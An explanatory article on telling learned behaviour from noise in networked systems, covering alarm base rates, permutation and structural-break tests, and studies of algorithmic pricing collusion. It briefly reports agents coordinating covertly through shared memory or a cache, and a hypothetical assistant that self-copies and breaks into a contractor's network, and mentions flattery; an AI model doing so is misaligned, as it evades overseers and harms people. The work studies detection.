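# Detecting emergent learning in deployed networked systems: how analysts tell stable learned behaviour from noise

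## What counts as learned behaviour, and why an alarm does not prove it

Detecting emergent learning in deployed networked systems means working out, usually from incomplete records, whether a group of connected programs has picked up a lasting new behaviour that nobody wrote into it. The programs may set prices, answer customers' questions or act as AI agents, which choose and carry out actions over many steps. Most AI agents are now built on a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. The detection methods come from computer security and statistics, and from psychology, where researchers have argued for about a century about what learning is.

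The remedy depends on whether an alarm comes from a fault or from learned behaviour. Unlike a fault, which goes away when someone fixes it, learned behaviour comes back whenever its conditions recur, and restarting the machines may not help.

### A fleet that changed on a Tuesday

On 18 November 2025, machines across the network of Cloudflare, a company that carries web traffic for other firms, began returning errors, recovered, and then failed again. Internal faults don't usually clear up on their own, so the company's engineers mistakenly suspected an attack (Cloudflare, 2025). The company's status page, which ran on entirely separate infrastructure, also went down, and some of the team concluded that an attacker was targeting both.

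The cause was a change staff had made to a database's permissions at 11:05 UTC, not an attack, and the status page had failed by coincidence. After the change, a query that built a configuration file started returning duplicate rows. The file doubled in size, and the software that read it crashed because the file exceeded a size limit. The database produced a new file every five minutes, but only some of its machines had the new permissions yet, so each file was good or bad depending on which machine ran the query.

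Now suppose the fleet had consisted of AI agents, and that instead of returning errors they had all begun to copy one another's files. An analyst would have to consider at least these causes:

- Chance. Some odd days are just odd days.
- A fault, an outage or a changed setting somewhere upstream.
- A new instruction in the text that every agent receives.
- A new model underneath, swapped in by the vendor.
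- People, either attacking the agents or operating some of them by hand.
- A change in the mix of agents, with no change in any one of them.
- Learning.

The swapped model is hard to classify. Its new behaviour may well be learned, but the learning happened in the developer's training run, before the fleet received the model.

### Learned, emergent, both or neither

Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, propose a definition meant to cover animals, machines and groups. Under it, a system learns when processing information from its surroundings changes something in the system, so that it can afterwards behave differently and reacts differently to the same information. For example, a person reacts differently the second time they hear that Paris is the capital of France. Learned behaviour is a pattern that a system acquires this way, through experience or training, that no designer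 wrote in, and that recurs when its conditions recur.

A system may learn something without showing it in its behaviour, which Lövdén and colleagues call the problem of behavioural silence. An analyst who watches only behaviour will miss such cases, so a log that shows no change in behaviour is poor evidence that nothing was learned.

Researchers who study unlikely learners have had to guard against mistaking other changes for learning. *Learning in Plants*, which discusses whether the sensitive plant *Mimosa pudica* can learn, points out that researchers never observe learning directly. They infer it from reproducible behaviour that follows some experience, and they exclude fatigue, development and temporary fluctuations. *Habits as learning enhancers* says that to call a change in behaviour learned is to offer a hypothesis about how a regularity in the environment caused it. Supporting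 that hypothesis takes more evidence than a jump in a graph.

Emergent behaviour is a different idea, though people often run the two together. It is a pattern of the whole system that arises from interaction and that nobody specified for any of the parts. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, write this as

F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ … ∧ F(π_N)

where each π is one agent's way of acting, the plain π is all of them acting together, and F is a yes-or-no check on whether behaviour meets the specification. The behaviour is emergent when checking the agents one at a time gives a different verdict from checking them together.

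In one example, two simulated agents start at equal distances from a gap in a wall, each with a target on the far side. Each takes its shortest route, so they reach the gap at the same moment and block each other permanently. This happens whether the agents learned their routes by trial and error or run a fixed route-planning algorithm that learns nothing, so emergent behaviour need not be learned. Behaviour can also be learned without being emergent, as when a single assistant picks up a habit of flattering its user with no other agent involved.

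Noise is variation that does not recur under the same conditions, whether it comes from chance, sampling or measurement. A confound is a cause other than learning that produces the same pattern. The permissions change in November 2025 was a confound for anyone who attributed the pattern to an intelligent opponent.

### Where learning can sit

If a fleet has learned something, the change must be stored somewhere. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) sorts the memory of language models into three stores: weights, the context window and external memory. The weights are the numbers that training sets, and they determine how the model turns input into output. The context window is the text the model is currently reading. External memory is a separate store that the agent can search.

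External memory matters a good deal here because it lets behaviour change while the model stays exactly as it was. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, give a formula that simplifies to

y ∼ f_θ(x ⊕ ψ(M, q))

The model f, with weights θ, produces the agent's output y from the current input x joined (⊕) to whatever the function ψ retrieves from the memory M for a query q. Experience changes the memory but not the weights, so comparing the weights from one day to the next would show no difference.

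A shared environment is a fourth place where learned behaviour can be stored. Ants leave scent on a trail and other ants follow it, so the colony's route is stored more in the ground than in any ant. Biologists call this stigmergy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists equivalents for AI agents, including shared documents, code repositories and task queues.

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. They gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared store of named entries, which each agent's instructions described as belonging to its own workspace. Two of the agents each held half of one problem. In one run, the first could work out that the digits of 861298 add up to 34, and the second that the digits of 659838 add up to 39. The correct answer was the product, 1326. Neither agent had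 the other's number, and no prompt mentioned other agents. With OpenAI's model gpt-6-astra, both agents still submitted the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 runs of a second version that another researcher had built separately. When the researchers gave each agent a private store with an identical interface, the count fell to 0 of 50 in both versions.

The model was the same across those conditions. The missing half of the answer was in the store, so an analyst who studied each agent alone could not have explained the success. Something similar happened outside the laboratory in July 2026, when agents at OpenAI used a shared software cache as a message board.

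Each location leaves its own trace when someone resets part of the system:

| Where the change sits | What shares it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Every copy of that model version | Going back to the earlier version |
| An agent's own memory | Whatever reads that memory | Wiping or restoring the memory |
| Text in the context window | One running copy | Ending the session |
| A shared environment | Everything that reads it, including agents started later | Cleaning or dividing the environment |

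### What an alarm is worth

Analysts usually begin with an alarm rather than a theory about storage. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) describes anomaly detection as treating everything unusual for a given user or computer as suspect and worth a look. The analyst records the system's normal behaviour as a baseline. Software then scores each new observation by its distance from that baseline and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. If an agent normally sends 40 messages an hour, give or take 5, then an hour with 58 messages scores 3.6 (the excess of 18 divided by 5), and a threshold of 3 would flag it.

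Lowering the alarm threshold catches more real changes but also raises more false alarms. The rarer real changes are, the larger the share of alarms that are false, and most people estimate this share poorly.

Take 10,000 agents, of which 10 have really changed. A detector catches 95% of changed agents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 true alarms on average, and 0.01 × 9,990 = 99.9 false ones. The share of alarms that are right is

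9.5 / (9.5 + 99.9) ≈ 8.7%

So more than nine in ten alarms from a detector that sounds excellent are false. Axelsson considered a harsher case, in which a small computer installation produces a million log records a day and two intrusions each touch about ten of them. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would have to limit false alarms to one per 100,000 harmless records for about two thirds of its alarms to be right. At one per 1,000, roughly 2% would be right. Twenty-odd years later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the warning still applied and that there was still no clear understanding of how low a false-alarm rate has to be.

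One fix is to require a second alarm. If another detector has the same error rates and errs independently, both will flag a changed agent with probability 0.95², which gives about 9.0 true double alarms, and an unchanged agent with probability 0.01², which gives about 1.0 false double alarm. About 90% of double alarms are then correct, but requiring both detectors to agree misses, on average, about half a changed agent more than using one.

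That result holds only if the detectors err independently. If an outage hits 100 unchanged agents and trips both detectors on all of them, false double alarms rise from 1 to about 101, and the share of double alarms that are correct drops to around 8%, slightly worse than with a single detector. Fleets of AI agents are especially prone to such shared failures. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents built on similar models tend to fail on the same inputs, so five agents going wrong together may amount to one piece of evidence.

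Even the 90% is only the probability that an agent has changed, and it doesn't explain why. On that Tuesday in November, the alarms were correct, but the engineers still spent hours finding the cause.

### Five checks

Showing that a changed behaviour was learned takes further tests. A stable learned behaviour should persist, recur in separate instances, respond to a deliberate disturbance as a strategy would, remain when the suspected confound is removed, and exceed what a stated null model predicts.

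Persistence is the easiest criterion to check and the easiest to meet without any learning. It rules out a passing fluctuation, but faults can persist too. The failures in Cloudflare's network, for example, became steady once every database machine had the new permissions. A learned behaviour may also stop for a while because the conditions for it are absent, so a better test is whether it returns when those conditions return.

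A behaviour recurs if it shows up again in instances that do not share memory, or better, in a system that somebody else built. Abrahamsson and colleagues counted the runs in which any agent read an entry that another agent had written. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 40 of 40 valid runs in the original system and 50 of 50 in the rebuilt one, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 2 of 50 and 4 of 50, so the difference between the models was stable. But in an earlier round, with different wording and a stricter program for reading the agents' replies, Haiku produced no valid runs because it wrote some prose before its commands and the program rejected them. An analyst could easily have mistaken this for a change in the model.

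A deliberate disturbance tests whether there is a strategy behind the pattern. With pricing programs, for instance, a researcher can force one program to cut its price and watch whether the other retaliates. In the arithmetic experiment, the private store served as a disturbance, and the gpt-6-astra agents responded by searching more for a value that never came. They carried out 6.2 store operations each, compared with 5.0 with the shared store. The researchers also tried the reverse, putting each agent's missing value in the store before the run began. Claude Sonnet 5, which had succeeded in 0 and 1 of 50 runs with an initially empty shared store, then succeeded in 48 and 50. This showed that it could use a partner's result, although it hardly ever stored one for a partner to find.

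Removing the confound can make the behaviour almost disappear. The agents' instructions in that experiment included an ordinary clause, "check your workspace again before submitting". With the clause, gpt-6-astra's agents read one another's entries in 50 of 50 runs. Without it, they did so in 1 of 50, in both versions of the experiment. Nobody had told the agents to coordinate, so the coordination was emergent, but it depended on that clause and was not a settled habit of the model. Behaviour on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, may likewise depend on the agents' instructions, and also on human involvement.

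A null model describes what the data would look like if the suspected behaviour were absent. It has to be specific enough that the data could contradict it. In the reworded round, OpenAI's gpt-5-nano appeared to coordinate in 17 of 50 runs, but its agents never listed what was in the store. They had picked the same generic names for their entries, such as "calc" and "temp", and overwritten one another's numbers. In 61 of 76 cases, an agent read back a name it had used itself and got another agent's number. A null model in which agents choose the same obvious names accounts for most of the data. When Abrahamsson and colleagues counted only reads of names that the reader had not itself written, the number of runs with apparent coordination fell from 17 to 2.

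An outsider can usually test whether a behaviour persists and recurs, and compare it with a null model. Disturbing the system or removing a confound requires control over it, which the company running the fleet has and most analysts don't. They have to wait for an outage or a policy change that has the same effect, and accept that other things may have changed on the same day.

### Shuffling six events

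One common way to build a null model is to shuffle labels. Suppose an analyst suspects that agents finish a task faster after reading a shared note. In six recorded runs, the three agents that had read the note took 4, 5 and 6 steps, and the three that had not took 7, 9 and 11. The averages are 5 and 9, a difference of 4.

If the note makes no difference, any three of the six runs could equally have been labelled "read". There are 20 ways to choose three runs from six, and the analyst computes the difference for each. Only the real arrangement gives the readers an advantage of 4 or more. The next best, with 4, 5 and 7 as the readers' runs, gives 3.3. The p-value is the share of arrangements that do at least as well as the real one, which here is 1/20, or 0.05. If the analyst would have taken slower readers as equally strong evidence of an effect, the mirror-image arrangement counts too, and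 the p-value is 0.10.

This is a permutation test. With M possible arrangements, the smallest possible p-value is 1/M, as *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) notes, so six events cannot give a p-value below 0.05 here, however extreme the data. Ten events split evenly allow 252 arrangements and a minimum of about 0.004. Twenty allow 184,756, and analysts usually take a random sample of them. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) does this for two groups of ten whose averages differ by 2.34 minutes, and gets a p-value of 0.005 from ten thousand random relabellings. When sampling, the analyst also counts the real arrangement. If b of m shuffles give a result at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1), which is never zero, hence the title of *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016).

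*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats permutation tests as tests of exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the data leaves its probability unchanged. A small p-value is evidence against that assumption but does not show why it fails. If all three readers ran on Tuesday and all three non-readers on Monday, a faster network on Tuesday would produce the same 0.05. The analyst could guard against this by shuffling labels only within each day, but here all the runs on a given day have the same label, so shuffling changes nothing. The six events therefore cannot separate the effect of the note from the effect of the day.

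### Which thing is supposed to have learned?

All of this assumes that the analyst knows what to count. That is rarely a problem with animals, because a rat is the same individual from one day to the next. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, separate four meanings of an AI agent's identity: the trained model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, the particular running process, and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated to it. One configuration can run as thousands of processes at once.

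Logs often record none of these cleanly, only a label such as an account name or an access key. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure of 45.6% for the share of organisations that run agents on shared keys. One label may therefore cover many agents, and an agent that restarts under a new name looks like a new agent. Unique identifiers for each running copy would help, but the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025)) judged such schemes to be at an early stage.

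In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) approach the problem from law, where a court may need to know which AI did the damage. They imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, brings in models from other companies, and eventually breaks into a defence contractor's network. By the time investigators arrive, some of the programs no longer exist, and it is unclear whether there were eighteen agents, one, or several dozen. Agents can also change piece by piece, with new weights one month and new instructions the next, until nothing of the original is left. Arbel and colleagues would draw the boundaries around shared goals, but they concede that outsiders must infer goals from behaviour, and that two copies can behave alike while pursuing different ends. This is nearly circular for an analyst trying to detect a change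 in an agent's behaviour, because the analyst would have to use behaviour to identify the agent in the first place.

The choice of unit alters the results. Suppose half a fleet makes 10 requests an hour and half makes 20, for an average of 15. If the operator retires the slow half and starts more copies of the fast one, the average rises to 20 and every alarm goes off, even though no program has changed. Or suppose 1,000 running copies of one model all show a new habit. An analyst who counts copies instead of models will record 1,000 confirmations instead of one, and a permutation test that shuffles the copies as though they were independent will return a p-value that is far too small.

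A workable rule is to choose the unit of analysis according to where the learning is suspected to be. If the change is in the weights, the unit is the model version. If it is in a private memory, the unit is the agent that keeps that memory, and if it is only in the current text, the unit is one running copy. For a change in a shared environment, the unit is the whole group that uses it, and the analyst may have only one such group to study. Units are easier to identify in the case of petrol stations, since each has a fixed address.

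## German petrol stations: finding pricing software that nobody reported

German petrol stations don't have to announce a change in how they set prices. According to trade publications, pricing software that uses machine learning became widely available to them in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of the stations that bought it, so they inferred the buyers from the stations' prices. They then asked whether the software had raised stations' margins, the gap between the retail and the wholesale price.

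*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), which summarises the same research, reports vendors' claims that their programs train on past prices, sales and costs, then keep adjusting as new results come in. Vendors also say that most customers let the programs run without human intervention. A program like that might learn by trial that undercutting the station across the road is unprofitable. If that station runs one too, prices could rise without any agreement, which economists call tacit collusion.

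The researchers needed to establish that particular stations had adopted the software, that adoption raised their margins, and that the rise came from something the software had learned, but the evidence gets weaker at each step.

### A price record for every station

Since August 2013, German stations have had to report every price change in real time to a public body, the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, which passes the prices on to apps and websites. The government wanted to help drivers find cheap petrol, but the same feed also lets a pricing program track every rival in town. In a December 2020 draft of their study, Assad, Clark and colleagues describe a database covering every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018.

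The raw files list price changes, so an analyst has to reconstruct the price at any moment by assuming that each price stood until the next one. Siemroth (2026), in *The Optimal Reset-Hour of a Once-Daily Petrol Price Increase Limit*, did this for about 14,000 stations on 15 weekdays in February 2026. The average price of a litre of ordinary petrol peaked at 187.92 cents between 07:00 and 08:00 and reached its low of 178.13 cents twelve hours later, probably because morning commuters have to fill up whatever the price, while evening customers shop around. Frequent price changes are therefore normal in this market, but a change from a station's own baseline might reveal the software.

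Clark and Ershov list four markers that the researchers tracked for each station:

- how many times a day it changed its price
- how quickly it responded when a competitor changed theirs
- how strongly its price reacted to shocks in the price of crude oil
- how strongly its price reacted to local weather shocks

Vendors advertise software that reacts quickly and continuously to market conditions, so all four markers should shift when a station installs it. The 2020 draft used a different set of three: the number of daily price changes, their average size, and the response time. The accepted version does not use average size.

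### Finding the date

For each marker at each station, Assad and colleagues looked for a structural break, a date at which the statistical properties of a series change and stay changed. They used the Quandt likelihood ratio test, which checks every plausible date and selects the one with the strongest evidence of a break.

Take an invented station. Over ten weeks, its average number of price changes a day runs

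5, 4, 6, 5, 4, 6, 9, 8, 10, 9

If the station kept the same method throughout, one average should describe all ten weeks. That average is 6.6, and the squared distances from it add up to 44.4 (S₀). If the station instead changed its method after week 6, the two periods need separate averages, which are 5 for the first six weeks and 9 for the last four. The squared distances from those two averages add up to only 6 (S₁).

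Two averages always fit at least as well as one, so some improvement means nothing. The F-statistic compares the improvement with the scatter that remains:

F = (S₀ − S₁) / (S₁ / (n − 2))

Here n is the number of weeks, and 2 is the number of averages. For a break after week 6, F is 38.4 / 0.75 = 51.2. The analyst repeats this for every candidate date with at least three weeks on each side, so that neither average is based on only one or two points.

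| Break after week | S₁ | F |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.4 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 12.0 | 21.6 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 51.2 |
| 7 | 19.7 | 10.0 |

Week 6 has the highest F-statistic, which makes it the best-candidate break.

The threshold for significance then needs to be higher, because the analyst tried five dates and kept the one with the largest F. Even on pure noise, the largest of five F values tends to be higher than the F from a single date chosen in advance. If the analyst had chosen week 6 in advance, any F above about 5.3 would be significant at the 5% level. For long series, the 5% threshold in standard tables is about 3.8 when the date is fixed beforehand, and a little under 9 when the analyst searches the middle 70% of the series.

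Ten weeks are too few for those tables, but the analyst can shuffle the weeks instead, as in a permutation test. There are 210 ways to place the four busiest weeks among the ten positions. With the date fixed after week 6, only the real placement gives an F as high as 51.2, so the p-value is 1/210, or about 0.005. If the analyst searches all five dates, one other placement also gives an F that high, with the four busiest weeks at the start and a break after week 4. This doubles the p-value to 2/210, or about 0.01. Searching more dates in a noisier series can raise it by much more.

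Real weeks are less interchangeable than shuffling requires. Busy weeks tend to follow busy weeks, and a slow drift can be mistaken for a break.

### Two breaks within four weeks

A break in one marker is poor evidence of new software, because a new manager or a new rival could also cause it. Assad and colleagues therefore counted a station as an adopter only if the most likely break dates for at least two of the four markers fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this criterion, according to Clark and Ershov.

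Some stations would meet this rule by luck, because every series has a week with the highest F-statistic, even if nothing happened. If a station's four best break dates fell at random across 100 weeks, at least two would be within four weeks of each other about 40% of the time, so a rule based only on dates would flag far too many unchanged stations. If each break must also pass a corrected 5% significance threshold, only about one unchanged station in 850 would qualify, provided the markers' errors are independent.

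More frequent price changes and faster responses to competitors are probably not independent evidence of pricing software. A manager who starts checking competitors' prices every hour will change prices more often and respond faster without any software.

The timing of the breaks is better evidence. Most fall in the summer of 2017, which is when vendors' promotional material suggests the tools became widely available in Germany. Random breaks would have been spread across the whole period. The clustering is good evidence that many stations changed their pricing method that summer, but it doesn't prove that any particular station did.

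The labels for individual stations do seem sensitive to the choice of markers. About 30% of stations counted as adopters with the three markers in the 2020 draft, compared with about 20% with the four used later. The test is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether a particular station had bought the software. Some wrong labels are acceptable in averages over thousands of stations, and if the errors are random, they usually make a real effect look smaller.

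### Borrowing the brand's decision

Comparing adopters' margins with everyone else's would still mislead. Well-run stations might be quicker to buy software and also earn more for other reasons. Or a station might buy it because a new competitor was reducing its profits, and the comparison could then hide a real benefit.

Assad and colleagues dealt with this by using an instrument, something that makes adoption more or less likely but affects a station's margin only through adoption. Their instrument was the brand headquarters' decision whether to back the software. A brand that backs it may subsidise it or train staff, as brands had done earlier with electronic payment, which makes adoption cheaper for good and bad stations alike. Headquarters didn't publish these decisions either, so the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that appeared to have adopted as a stand-in.

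In a simplified example, suppose 40% of brand A's stations adopt the software and 10% of brand B's do. Margins rise by an average of 0.6 cents per litre across all of brand A's stations and 0.3 cents across all of brand B's. Brand A's adoption rate is 30 percentage points higher and its margin increase is 0.3 cents larger, so the estimated effect of adopting is 0.3 / 0.3 = 1 cent per litre. This method compares whole brands, so it avoids comparing stations whose managers were keen to adopt with stations whose managers were reluctant.

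This works only if the brands differed in nothing else that affected margins at the time. That is a strong assumption, because brands renegotiate supply contracts, launch loyalty schemes and change their pricing promises. Shell, for example, had introduced a price-matching guarantee in 2015. The instrument is also weak because it comes from the same break tests as the adoption labels. If a headquarters told its managers to reprice more often by hand, breaks would appear across the brand, and both the labels and the instrument would wrongly indicate that it had adopted software.

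The best reply is in the 2020 draft, where Assad and colleagues used a different instrument, the availability and quality of broadband near each station. Most pricing software runs in the cloud and is of little use without a fast connection, whereas a loyalty scheme or an order to reprice by hand doesn't need one. The estimates were similar, though somewhat larger. Broadband is an imperfect instrument, since fast internet may also bring more drivers with price-comparison apps. But its obvious problems differ from those of the brand instrument, so the rough agreement between the two gives the result some support.

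### Where margins rose

On average, adoption raised margins by about 15%. The average hides a sharp pattern by type of market, which is the most persuasive part of the study:

| Market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| Adopters with no local competitor | No increase |
| Two or three stations, only some adopt | No increase |
| Two or three stations, all adopt | Up almost 40%, compared with markets where none adopted |

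The percentages come from Clark and Ershov's summary of the accepted version, and the rows without an increase come from the published abstract by Assad and colleagues. Other accounts differ slightly. The 2020 draft had 9% for the average and 38%, or 3.2 cents per litre, for two-station markets where both stations adopted. MSI (2024) gave 30% for the last row in its announcement of a webinar by Ershov. The pattern across markets did not change.

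Margins rose only where every competitor had changed its pricing method. This pattern counts against two explanations for the rise. If the software only predicted demand better or tracked wholesale prices more closely, stations with no competition should also have gained, but their margins did not rise, and in the 2020 draft their highest prices fell. If the software's advantage lay in watching rivals, a lone adopter in a two-station market should have gained something, and it didn't.

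Something local could still have both raised margins and led every station in the area to adopt the software. The instrument is meant to address this possibility, and how well it does so depends on how well its underlying assumption holds. The results are strong evidence that adoption softened competition, but they don't show how.

Outsiders don't know whether neighbouring stations bought the same product, which is a large gap in the evidence. If they did, the two copies might share data or apply the same formula to the same inputs, and analysts should study the vendor's system. If the stations bought rival products, the programs would have had to arrive at high prices separately, and analysts should study each station's program. Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities take a census of the software to find out.

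### A year before margins moved

A better formula should raise margins as soon as a station switches it on, whereas a program that learns by trial needs time. In the 2020 draft, Assad and colleagues used this difference as a test. In markets with two stations, margins started to rise only about a year after both had adopted the software, and they concluded that the algorithms had learned to collude tacitly. Simulated pricing programs also take a long time to settle on a strategy.

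The argument became less prominent over time. In a January 2021 draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) dropped the explicit claim that margins should rise immediately without learning, but still read the delay as a sign of learning. Clark and Ershov's summary doesn't mention the delay and bases the case for collusion on market type and on how stations responded to price cuts.

A delay is consistent with learning, but also with several more ordinary explanations. Most of the breaks date from mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018, so a typical market has only about six months of data from "a year later", all in the second half of 2018. A regional supply problem in those months could look like slow learning. Comparing markets that adopted early with markets that adopted late could separate the two, because a learning delay should follow each market's own adoption date, while an outside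 event should affect them all at the same time.

People may also have needed the year to get used to the software. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants chose whether to hand their pricing to an algorithm. Many did, but they repeatedly overrode it and undercut algorithmic prices, which discouraged further adoption. The experiment produced only limited evidence that the algorithms favoured collusion. If German managers started out equally wary, margins might have risen only once they stopped interfering with the software. Vendors say that most customers leave it alone, though they may be describing customers who have had it for a while.

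Alternatively, the managers of competing stations may have done the learning. A manager who cuts the price and sees the software at the station opposite match it within minutes, week after week, will eventually stop cutting. Margins then rise after a delay, although the software may have followed one fixed rule throughout.

### Matching a price cut

How the stations reacted to each other's prices helps a little. After all the stations in a market had adopted the software, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but not more likely to follow a price increase. According to the 2020 draft, the more expensive of two stations also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one, and these changes came at about the same time as the rise in margins. The researchers believe the algorithms had learned that undercutting is pointless if the other station always follows.

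Part of this result comes from how the researchers picked the stations. Speed of response to rivals is one of the adoption markers, so a group of "adopters" will contain many stations whose response speed changed. But this selection can't explain why the stations responded faster to cuts and not to increases, or why the change coincided with the rise in margins, so those details are evidence of a strategy.

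They are weaker evidence that the software learned the strategy, because a programmer could write "match every cut at once and ignore increases" in a line or two. Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023) uses a model to show that simple algorithms that respond to rivals' prices can raise prices even when firms compete. A firm that knows its rival's software will match any cut has little reason to cut, so neither firm needs to have learned or agreed to anything. The January 2021 draft mentions another possibility from the literature, that algorithms may reach high prices through correlated mistakes.

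An analyst would want to read the code, or run the program against a rival that cuts its price on command, to establish that no designer wrote the rule in. Neither is possible with the German price data. In an earlier short paper, *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) describe the breaks as a way to identify changes in pricing technology. The breaks support this more modest claim best. The researchers also say that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any fuel brand or software firm they mention.

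### Markets where the supplier is known

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) collected by hand a record of which American property managers had adopted pricing software, so they did not have to guess who used it. They combined this record with rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. Adopters' rents fell further in downturns and rose further in recoveries, as one would expect of software that follows the market closely. But a model in which users of the same software maximise their joint profit also fitted the data better than one in which each maximises its own. The estimated cost to tenants was $25 a month per flat.

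*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) studied large batteries in Australia's electricity market, which store cheap power, often midday solar power, and sell it in the evening. Their owners mostly leave the bidding to software from an outside supplier, and Eschenbaum linked each battery to its supplier by hand. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two thirds of the capacity whose supplier is known.

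Batteries with the same supplier bid alike, but they might do so merely because the same software reads the same forecast. To get past this, Eschenbaum looked for money left on the table. The method takes a battery that held back power by pricing it above the market, and recalculates the whole market as if it had offered that power at the going rate. If the owner would have earned more, the owner's own profit can't explain the actual bid. The calculation then adds the profits of other firms' batteries that use the same software, with a weight λ between 0 and 1. The actual bid makes sense if

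Δ(owner's profit) + λ × Δ(profits of other owners on the same software) ≤ 0

where Δ is the change that the alternative bid would have brought. Suppose the alternative would have earned the owner $100 more and cost the others $120. Holding back then makes sense only if λ is at least 0.83, as though the software counted a competitor's dollar as worth at least 83 cents of the owner's.

Eschenbaum's estimate of λ for the evening peak is close to 1, but only where one supplier's software controls more than roughly 30% of the battery capacity priced near the market rate. Below that level, the test finds no effect, though it is sensitive enough to detect one. Above about 70%, one owner again dominates the supplier's capacity, and there are too few separate firms to test. Consumers pay an extra $5.5 million or so a year.

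These checks are better than any the petrol data allowed. Eschenbaum assembled 500 placebo groups of batteries that used different suppliers but matched the real groups in number and size, and none explained the bids as well as the real ones (p ≤ 0.010). The effect is concentrated in bids that the software revised in the last fifteen minutes before the power was needed, when forecasts are accurate, and disappears in bids lodged more than an hour ahead, so the researcher's hindsight is unlikely to explain it. Eschenbaum also ran the method on batteries that share an owner, and it correctly detected that they maximise joint profit.

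This evidence makes a strong case that shared software changed how competitors behave. As in Germany, it is unclear whether the software learned to do so. A supplier could have written software that optimises all its customers' batteries together, or the behaviour could have developed as the software adapted to results. The bids would look the same in both cases. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) raises a related question about American rents. Landlords who pool their data may charge different rents simply because they are better informed, without colluding, so a test has to separate that effect from coordination.

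A rule proposed by Germany's economics ministry on 11 March 2026 may provide another test. It would let petrol stations raise their prices only once a day but cut them as often as they liked. Austria has had such a rule since 2011. The rule would spoil the frequency marker, because every station would show a break on the same date. It would also make matching a price cut much more expensive, since a station that followed its rival down could not raise its price again until the next permitted increase. If margins in fully automated markets depend on quick retaliation followed by quick recovery, the rule should affect them more than margins elsewhere.

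## Pricing programs under test: a learned strategy or an accident of learning

Two pricing programs can settle on high prices for different reasons. Each may have learned that the other will match a price cut, so undercutting isn't profitable. Or both may have stopped trying out prices too early to discover that undercutting would be profitable. An outsider sees the same steady, high prices either way. The German petrol data couldn't show which had happened, but in a simulation a researcher can force one program to cut its price and watch how the other responds.

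Economists usually reserve the term "collusion" for high prices sustained by reward and punishment. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) call this kind genuine, and call collusion spurious when the programs are simply missing a chance to earn more.

### A table of guesses

The experiment that most of this dispute concerns is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They used Q-learning, a simple way for a program to learn by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can be in and a column for every price it can charge. Each cell holds its current guess, Q, at the total profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation. After each trial the program corrects one cell:

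new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, p′)]

Here s is the situation, p the price charged, π the profit just earned and s′ the situation that results. The last term uses the highest value in the row for s′. The learning rate α sets how far one trial moves the estimate, and δ sets the weight given to profit one period later.

The main experiment uses α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95. If a cell holds 5.0, the program earns 0.25, and the best cell in the next row holds 5.2, the new value is 0.85 × 5.0 + 0.15 × (0.25 + 0.95 × 5.2), or about 5.03. Cells the program doesn't visit don't change, so learning is slow.

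A program that always picked the price with the highest Q would never test the others. These programs therefore chose a price at random with probability e^(−βt), where t counts periods. With β at four millionths, they chose at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2% of the time after a million.

Two firms sold similar products that cost 1 to make, and each firm could choose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. The situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so the table had 225 rows, one for each pair, and 3,375 cells. If each firm maximised its own profit in a single round, both would charge about 1.47. A monopolist owning both would charge about 1.93. *Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022), a detailed critique of the experiment, puts the profit per firm at 0.2229 under competition and 0.3375 under monopoly.

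### When a program has settled

Calvano and colleagues stopped a session when neither program's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 periods in a row. Nearly all sessions met this condition. With settings in the middle of the range they tried, this took 850,000 periods on average, or about eight years if each period lasted five minutes.

This is a strict test of persistence, but a program passes it only when it has almost stopped experimenting and little can still change the table. The rule shows that the programs have finished learning, but not whether they learned well.

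To measure how far profits had risen, the researchers used an index they call the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

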